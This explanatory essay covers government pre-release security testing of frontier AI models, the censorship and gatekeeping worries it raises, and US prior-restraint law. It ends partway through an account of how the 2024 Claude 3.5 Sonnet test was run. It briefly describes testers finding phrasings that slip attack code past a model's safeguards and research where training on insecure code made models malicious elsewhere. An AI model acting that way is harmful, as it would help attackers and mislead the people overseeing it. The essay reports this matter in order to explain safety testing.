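# Government access to frontier AI models for security testing, and the fear of censorship and gatekeeping

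## What government access to an AI model involves

Government access to frontier AI models means that a public agency examines a powerful AI system, usually before its developer offers it to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have let US government testers try their models since 2024, and Britain has its own testing body. The testers look mainly for a few dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They want to find these abilities early enough for hospitals, banks and power companies to prepare.

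The practice became a political dispute in June 2026. President Trump signed an order inviting companies to show the government their strongest models before release, and ten days later his Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Critics on the left and the right argued that whoever can delay a release can also decide who gets a model, and perhaps what it may output.

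### Models, weights and servers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can summarize a contract, write software or operate a computer. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner notes that models drop out of this category as better ones arrive. He puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build such models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A government that wants access therefore needs to deal with only a handful of firms, which makes a testing scheme practical but also makes it easy to single out one firm.

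US policy also uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model." Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), defines this as a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Even a model that leads the world in chemistry is not covered if its hacking ability falls short of that threshold.

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network acts on another, and training adjusts the weights until the output improves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, so it matters a great deal who holds it.

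Most frontier AI companies keep their model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. The user types into an app, or a program sends a request through an interface called an API, and the company's servers run the model and send back the result. The company can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and explains that a developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are available to the public, can run it in private, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass the altered version on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes opening a model as irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still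 open it later.

A government can cut off every user of a served model at once by ordering the company to withdraw it. Once a model's weights are published, an order can at best make websites remove their copies, while other copies remain on private machines. Officials must therefore use any power to stop an open-weight model before publication, when they can only forecast harm, without evidence that it has occurred.

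The same irreversibility makes open weights appealing to people who distrust gatekeepers. The benefits Tse and colleagues list include letting defenders run such models on their own equipment, without depending on a few providers, and spreading power over AI beyond a small set of countries and companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on one test of practical biological knowledge. If rivals publish something similar within months, holding back a served model delays access to its capabilities only until then.

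### What counts as a release

Companies usually give people access to a model in stages. Employees use it first, and outsiders learn little about it during this stage. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses at this stage too. Next, the company may give the model to selected partners. Then it opens the service to the public, and a few companies later publish the weights. A developer can stop at any stage or skip some. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so an agency can test those models without anyone's permission.

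Pre-deployment access means letting an outside body use or examine a model before release, whether that release is to selected organizations or to the public. The June order provides for up to 30 days of government access to a covered model before the company gives it to "trusted partners", organizations that receive a model before everyone else. The order does not define the term. Public release may come well after the 30 days end.

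### Who does the testing, and who can forbid

The main American tester is a small center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the name used below for every period. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 change in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center's mandate has changed less than its name, and according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs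 unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute ("the UK institute" from here on), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to Garance Burke's Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026).

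The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, handles the classified side of testing, and its director decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, guards civilian government networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure protect theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, decides which technology needs a license before it can go to foreigners. The bureau answers to the same cabinet secretary as CAISI, but it can deny a license, while CAISI tests models by invitation.

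### A ladder of six powers

"Access" can cover six separate powers, ranging in strength from a courtesy briefing to a veto.

1. Being told about a model. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI previewed its plans and the model's capabilities to the US government.
2. Testing it. The UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.
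3. Advising on fixes. Suppose a tester finds a way of phrasing requests that gets working attack code past a model's safeguards. The tester reports it, and the company closes the hole.
4. Helping choose early users. The June order provides for companies and the government to select together the trusted partners that will get a covered model first.
5. Delaying or stopping a release. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the plainest American case.
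6. Shaping what the model will say. Chinese regulators withhold approval from public chatbots until they are satisfied that the answers fit "core socialist values", as Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts in Loesel (2026), *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for testing. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words. White-box access gives evaluators all of the internals and lets them retrain the model to see what it could be made to do. Deeper access reduces false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that testing misses.

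Even a black-box test can reveal a lot if the company switches off its safeguard classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones) and supplies a version of the model without refusals. Evaluators then see what the model would do for someone who had got past the protections. Such a version is dangerous in the wrong hands, but companies can reduce this risk by having evaluators work through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave the company. Evaluators also usually have little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that independent evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, though it cites CAISI and the UK institute as examples of deeper access.

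Advice on fixes can also go to people unconnected with the model. If a model can break into a widely used program, the flaw should be fixed in that program. The June order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check software flaws and prioritize the release of patches.

### The security hope

The case for access is that a model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them gives attackers an advantage as soon as they get it. A few weeks' warning lets defenders fix the worst flaws first, and a rural hospital or a local water company has little other protection. The developer cannot organize this alone because it lacks the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. If it publishes the model's weights, it also cannot recall them.

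Nearly all of that needs only the first three rungs: being told, testing and advising on fixes. But some defenders will need the model itself to search their own systems, so the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate", which already involves choosing early users. And if the repairs take longer than planned, only delaying the model's release gives defenders more time.

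### The civil-liberties worry

Gatekeeping, or control over who may release or use a model, begins on the fourth rung, because choosing early users means excluding others. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee.

The GPT-5.6 launch shows how hard it can be to tell one level of government access from the next. The model went first to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had told the government about these partners' participation. A source quoted the day before in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) referred to "government-approved partners", which implies that the government had the stronger power to approve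 them. The restrictions also delayed the open launch OpenAI had planned. The company complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

Content control, which means deciding what a model will or will not say, is the sixth rung. A government can also block a model for reasons unrelated to its output, and some free-speech advocates object to that too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that export controls like those on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can do far more harm to speech and access to information than pressure against particular kinds of speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that free expression requires access to the tools.

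The deeper fear is that officials could censor a model without leaving a trace. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model earns nothing from it until officials approve it, so they could influence its content with a private hint instead of an order. The public would see only that the model had become careful about certain subjects. The free-speech organization FIRE describes the result as "forcing AI engineers to reshape their models to fit every new political climate". Officials could also easily find a threat to make. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

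### Whether one rung leads to the next

Most of these critics accept some government involvement. Loesel, who fears escalation most openly, wants CAISI's voluntary testing to continue and supports a proposal that companies share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. EFF accepts that real cyber risks may ultimately justify limited rules. Conner would have Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. These critics and the defenders of early access disagree about whether limited measures, once in place, lead to stricter ones.

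Loesel gives the clearest account of how that could happen. Approval might at first require proof that the model will not help anyone build a cyberweapon. A later administration might require proof that the model produces nothing officials consider harmful, and after that an explanation of why the model disagrees with federal policy. No single step looks large, partly because advice on fixes already restricts what a model will say, as when a model refuses to write attack code. This differs from content control in the subject of the restriction and in whether the company is free to decline.

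Conner's historical example is China, where platforms had to register their algorithms from 2022 and public AI services had to undergo security assessments from 2023. By his account, a light registration requirement became a license with ideological conditions. China is a real example of that change, but a weak guide to how far an American agency could go, since Chinese regulators faced no courts applying anything like the First Amendment. A clause in the June order also rules out reading its early-access section as authority for mandatory licensing. Conner replies that companies can end up waiting for approval even when a scheme is formally voluntary, which he calls de facto licensing.

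Some of the pressure to expand government review of AI models comes from security concerns rather than politics. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified three possible weaknesses in voluntary review: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the danger. The obvious remedies are to make review mandatory, cover more models and allow more time.

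## How courts have treated government permission to publish

Since 1931, the US Supreme Court has presumed that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A prior restraint blocks expression before it is published, rather than punishing it afterwards, and can take the form of a rule requiring official permission to publish. People who call government review of AI models censorship are relying on this presumption, but it helps them only if a model or its output counts as speech, which the courts have not settled. Judges also developed the rule for formal orders, so it is harder to apply when a company withholds a model because an official asked it to.

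### Bans on newspapers and a magazine

Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters and was full of antisemitic abuse. A state law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge used it against Near. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law five to four. The majority reasoned that the officials could sue for libel after an article appeared, but the state could not silence the paper in advance. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for exceptions, writing that in wartime the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. Government lawyers have argued from that example ever since.

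In June 1971, the *New York Times* began printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration got a court order halting the series. About two weeks later, the Supreme Court lifted the ban, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, and publication resumed. The Court's brief joint opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the ban. Lawyers now quote a sentence from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion as the test. He would have allowed a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only one other justice joined his opinion, so the test has less authority than its fame suggests.

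The government did win once, in a 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how the bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, no matter who works it out. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal trial judge blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly curtailing the magazine's rights would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that might help bring on a nuclear war. Six months later a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case and the magazine ran the article, so no higher court reviewed the ban.

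That leaves a single trial-court ruling as the best precedent for blocking publication of dangerous technical information, and the ban in that case failed once somebody else had the information. The judge also had plenty of evidence about what hydrogen bombs do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study sympathetic to strict controls on AI, finds no clear precedent for banning publication over a speculative danger, even an existential one. A government that wanted to block a model would therefore have a much stronger case with a test result than with a forecast. This gives it a legal reason, besides the practical ones, to want access before release.

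### Licensing and the Freedman test

A licensing scheme works differently from a court order against one newspaper. Everybody has to apply, and most applicants get a yes. Maryland once ran such a scheme for films. Ronald Freedman, who managed a Baltimore theater, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. It did not abolish film boards, but it required them to have three safeguards:

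1. A short, fixed deadline. Within a brief period set in advance, the censor must either issue the license or go to court to stop the film.
2. The burden on the censor. The censor has to start the court case and prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor need not prove that it does.
3. Prompt court review. A judge must reach a final decision quickly, and until then any restraint may only keep things as they are.

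In other licensing cases, courts have also required clear standards, so that officials cannot approve their friends and refuse their critics. An AI review would fail the first safeguard if officials could keep asking for more tests, and the second if the company had to prove its model harmless.

The Court later made an exception in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a dispute over permits for rallies in a city park. It held that a content-neutral scheme does not need the *Freedman* procedures. A content-neutral rule applies whatever the speaker's subject or opinion, as a limit on crowd size does. The scheme's standards must still be clear enough for a court to review decisions made under them. The exception could matter a great deal for AI, because a government defending an AI licensing law would argue that the law is content-neutral.

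### Encryption and the idea that code is speech

Cryptography is the nearest precedent for today's voluntary testing. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing work on codes, a field the NSA had until then had almost to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the main engineering society that its authors might be breaking arms-export law. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then lifted it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

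No court had to judge the arrangement because authors could refuse. A professor who ignored the NSA risked fairly little, since the agency had no say in the professor's salary or the journal's decision. An AI company that sells to federal agencies and may need export licenses is in a much weaker position to refuse.

In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a license, and posting the code on the internet counted as exporting it. The rules exempted printed code, so a programmer could mail a book of code abroad but needed a license to send the same code on a disk.

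Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he wanted to publish and discuss Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The case concerned source code, the text that programmers write and read, which other software translates into object code for the machine to run. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that nobody would doubt that requiring a license for papers with equations was a prior restraint. It then rejected the licensing rules for much the same reasons that Maryland's film board had failed. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, some decisions had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal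 in court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but in early 2000 the government loosened its rules so much that the dispute faded. That same year the Sixth Circuit decided *Junger v. Daley*. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption code for a course on computers and the law. The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that courts must also weigh what the code does when it runs. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show an important interest and a rule that serves it reasonably well. Strict scrutiny, the test for most rules aimed at content, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

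The Ninth Circuit panel ruled only on source code and expressly took no position on object code. The two courts used different tests, and the stricter ruling is no longer binding. Later judges have tended to accept that code can be speech but still rule for the government. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) cites a 2022 case over a copyright law. The government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but won because the law targeted what the code did.

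EFF, which fought the encryption cases, now argues that export controls on AI models such as Anthropic's raise the same concerns, especially when officials impose them without clear standards. This is persuasive as a complaint about the licensing process, since the *Bernstein* panel objected to vague standards and unreviewable refusals. It is less persuasive as a claim about the models themselves, because both courts protected text that people read and discuss, and people rarely read frontier models.

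### Pressure without an order

None of this law applies directly when officials only make a request. When the White House issued its order on early access in June 2026, the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* announced "The Prior Restraint Era", which is close to Conner's charge of de facto licensing. To prove that charge in court, someone would have to show coercion. The law on coercion comes from cases about jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict what others may say or read.

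*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned pressure on book distributors from the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone. It sent distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited them. One distributor pulled the listed books, and the publishers sued. Despite the letters' polite wording, the Supreme Court found that this was a system of censorship with none of the safeguards it would need to be lawful.

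The Court returned to the subject twice in 2024. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. Officials may argue and criticize, but they may not threaten a company with regulatory action in order to punish someone else's speech. Judges consider the official's tone and powers, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the words as a threat. The NRA still lost its claim for damages, because an appeals court found in 2025 that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to hold Vullo personally liable.

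The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, by contrast, lost. Two states and five social-media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. Their evidence included many angry emails from the White House. The Court held, six to three, that they had no standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue. The platforms had been removing such posts before officials complained, and had their own reasons to continue. The plaintiffs could not trace a particular removal to a particular official, or show that the same officials would probably cause another one.

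The NRA's case could go forward because it could point to a specific offer from one regulator to one insurer, while the *Murthy* plaintiffs showed a great deal of government pressure but could not clearly connect it to what happened to their own posts. Users of an AI model would find that connection even harder to show. The company can nearly always attribute a new refusal to its own safety policy or to concern about lawsuits and bad press, without mentioning the government. The change may also come from training, which leaves no deleted post as evidence. The company would know what officials had said to it, but it might not want to sue them. Without a written record of official requests, a court would probably never reach the constitutional question.

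### Training code and weights

If a case got that far, the judge would have to ask exactly what the government had restricted. Mark and Scher separate the algorithms used to train and run a model from its weights and its output. They think the algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them in programming languages, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle. A court might give less protection to a company's secret code than to a professor's published work.

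They argue that weights are different because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine without conveying anything to a human reader. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. But the panel left that question open, so the case gives their argument less support than they suppose.

Another difficulty with the unreadability argument is that the law protects a song stored in a music file, though nobody reads the file's numbers either. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph keeps its protection when it is turned into a JPEG, and that a model could be described as a compressed copy of mostly expressive training material. They deny that this protects the weights, because a person intended to express something with the photograph, whereas nobody intends any particular message in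 the weights. That is a better argument than unreadability, but it makes the status of weights depend on the status of the model's output.

A restriction on weights might burden speech even if weights are not speech. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade group that sues over internet regulation, compared models to a newspaper's ink and paper, which a state may not single out for a tax. An order against publishing a model's weights takes away the means of producing its output. Whether that matters constitutionally again depends on whether the output is speech.

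### Output, and the people who read it

Neither Mark and Scher nor Atkinson and colleagues think that a model has speech rights of its own, but they disagree about the speech rights of the people involved. Mark and Scher see a model as a tool that amplifies its user's message. Someone who asks for a campaign leaflet means to communicate, even if the wording comes out differently than expected. The argument works well for that case but badly for a user who asks a question and has no message to send, and it gets weaker as models do more without instructions.

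Atkinson and colleagues argue that virtually no output of a general-purpose model is speech, because speech requires a human who intends to convey something. Paint spilled from a knocked-over can is not speech in the way that paint on a canvas is. The developer does not know what the model will write next, and companies even disclaim the results, as Google does when it tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views. The user's prompt only makes some answers more likely than others. A person who then publishes the text is speaking, but generating it is a separate act that the Constitution does not cover.

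This position would allow the government too much control. FIRE warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if output is not speech, the government gets "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. Atkinson and colleagues try to limit that power by proposing a weak form of intermediate scrutiny for laws that would affect what people go on to say, but they do not derive that standard from any case about AI. They also concede that output may qualify as speech where a developer directs a model toward a particular result. Developers now direct their models a great deal, and an official who wanted to change a model's politics would focus on those choices. Atkinson and colleagues' list of things that models cannot do, such as make significant innovations, has also dated quickly, but their main argument could still hold because it rests on intention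 rather than ability.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that when a company selects training data, sets objectives and decides what its model will refuse, it exercises editorial control of the kind the Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social-media feeds. The comparison is reasonable but untested. In *Moody* the Court discussed platforms that applied their own content rules to other people's posts, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a platform that left such decisions to AI would have the same claim to protection. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, also concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content, but regrets this because the same doctrine blocks laws against fake pornography and mass deception.

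The argument from listeners' rights doesn't require identifying a speaker who has First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Foreign governments had no First Amendment rights to assert, so the decision rested on the rights of the people who wanted to read the mail. At the September panel, Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, whom Americans have a right to read even though he is dead and has no rights himself. EFF applies the same argument to chatbots.

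Probably the strongest argument against government control of content is that favoring one viewpoint deprives human readers of the other side. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that, for this reason, the government may not discriminate between viewpoints even in rules aimed at AI. Speech the law already leaves unprotected, such as extortion or false advertising, stays unprotected when a machine writes it. According to Atkinson and colleagues, he would extend the principle to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random, so the government could not require it to answer "Yes" when asked whether some opinion is correct. They find the example absurd, but it shows that a court could strike down an order to slant a model's answers without deciding whether the model speaks.

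But Sunstein acknowledges a gap in the argument. Aristotle and the foreign propagandists were people, and he calls it an unanswered question whether anyone has a right to read something no person wrote. Listeners' rights also do little against gatekeeping, because the cases protect people who want to hear from a willing speaker. If a company agrees to hold its model back for a month, its customers have no willing speaker, and no court is likely to order a release.

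### The first rulings on AI output

The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and she sued its maker, Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of them proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

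Critics attacked the decision at once. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) reads it as leaving open the possibility that a chatbot's words are not speech, and calls that unfortunate. But Conway had declined to decide the question at an early stage of the case, which is not a ruling against the company. She also chose not to send the question to an appeals court, and the parties later settled. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance. The issue is now before another federal court in Florida. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense there against a widow who says ChatGPT helped plan the shooting that killed her husband.

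A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 bars companies from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on free-speech grounds. The trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while it considers the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Judges normally weigh a challenger's chance of winning before they do this, so the order is mildly encouraging for the view that AI output is speech. But CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges accepted that view.

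Both disputes also concern harm from a product already on the market, so neither court had to consider a government that wanted to examine a model before its release.

### Whether an approval law could survive

Mark and Scher think Congress could require approval before a company releases a frontier model, even if courts treat models or their output as speech. They would class the requirement as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing scheme whose constitutionality depends on its procedures, so they would include the *Freedman* safeguards and clear standards. They think secrecy rules for AI research would be harder to defend because a court would treat those as a direct ban on publication and apply something like Stewart's test.

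Much then depends on whether safety tests are content-neutral. Mark and Scher say they could be, since the tests look for dangerous conduct such as deception or hacking. They contrast this with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. The two differ, but a test for bioweapon instructions still has to examine what the text says, as Mark and Scher admit. They also admit that training a model to pass one test can change its behavior elsewhere. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models became malicious on unrelated subjects, and safety training can worsen political bias. A narrow security requirement could therefore shift what a model says about politics even if no one in government wanted it to.

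If a court applied strict scrutiny, the government's best precedent would be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was coming. Mark and Scher take this to mean that future harms can justify a restriction, and they think the risk of biological weapons would persuade a judge more easily than the risk of humans losing control of AI. But the *Holder* majority stressed that the case concerned help coordinated with known terrorist organizations. A company that releases a model to everyone is not coordinating with anyone, so a court would have to extend the precedent to cover it.

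The scheme would also need a statute. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political importance only with clear permission from Congress. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has such permission for AI models in general. NIST, CAISI's parent body, can write standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration invoked for its 2023 AI order, exists to secure supplies for national defense and would be a poor basis for keeping a product off the market.

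Even with a statute, the agency would have trouble keeping up with new models. After the agency drafts a major new regulation, the White House normally reviews it for up to 90 days, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House reviews it for up to another 90 days before it becomes final. Congress could waive some of these steps. But if the agency then rewrote its criteria every few months, it would have a harder time showing a judge the clear standards that licensing law requires.

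## Testing by agreement and the first censorship charge, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, neither the United States nor Britain required companies to get approval before releasing an AI model. Both relied on companies agreeing to give testers access. The United States also legally required companies to report on very large models, but that requirement lasted less than fifteen months. China required approval before a public chatbot could launch. In December 2024, staff of a US congressional committee charged that federal work on AI safety was a way of controlling speech.

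### The first promises

Britain got the first promise of access. In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each to let officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He announced the deal in June as "early or priority access", before anyone had settled what that meant. His officials asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused because other governments, democratic or not, would then want them too. The officials soon realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and dropped the request.

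The testers also worried that if the tests ran on a company's own servers, its employees could read the questions and adjust the model to pass. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and to let testers stay anonymous. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to plan advanced experiments with a harmless virus could also plan them with a dangerous one.

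In July 2023, seven American companies made a broader set of promises to the White House. They agreed to protect their models' weights, to research social harms such as bias and discrimination, and to have outsiders test the models before release. FedScoop reported that 16 companies had signed by August 2024. The promises put weapons testing and work on bias in one document, which made it easier for critics to treat them as one project.

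### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden added a compulsory element on October 30, 2023. Executive Order 14110 used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a general model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). By outside estimates, no model then on sale had passed the higher threshold.

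The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected those weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, this requirement covered any tests the company had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication.

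This reporting section gave the government information about a model and what its developer had found, but it did not require a company to hand over the model or wait for permission to release it. A company could also work out whether the rule applied by counting the computation, which it cannot do under the 2026 order because the threshold is classified. But computation is a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model may be better at hacking.

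The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority, because earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible shortages and production crises. No court ruled on this argument. The Congressional Research Service records that President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not yet finished its permanent reporting rules.

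### Two institutes and the August agreements

In November 2023, Sunak turned his task force into the UK institute, and the Commerce Department announced CAISI. By January 2025, the UK institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, and two people told TIME that the test found no significant new risks.

In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said, "we're not a regulatory organization". A month later, on August 29, 2024, CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding with each company set out how CAISI would get that company's major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, CAISI would work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements. The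 announcement mentioned no minimum testing period and no penalty for releasing a model before testing was finished.

### How the testers examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet

That autumn, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22. They had it for what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls "a limited period". They had black-box access, working from outside the model. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, describe four steps:

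1. Staff ran draft tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the setup that made the model seem weaker than it was.
2. They changed the prompts and the software around the model to fix those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few more bugs and wrote up their findings. Anthropic saw the initial findings before it released the model.

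For the hacking and programming tests, the model worked as an agent inside a sealed virtual computer. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed a command, the computer ran it, and the result went into the next prompt. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

The testers ran the same kinds of tasks on three models already on the market: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview. If a new model is no better at hacking than one people have used for months, releasing it probably adds little danger.

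| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
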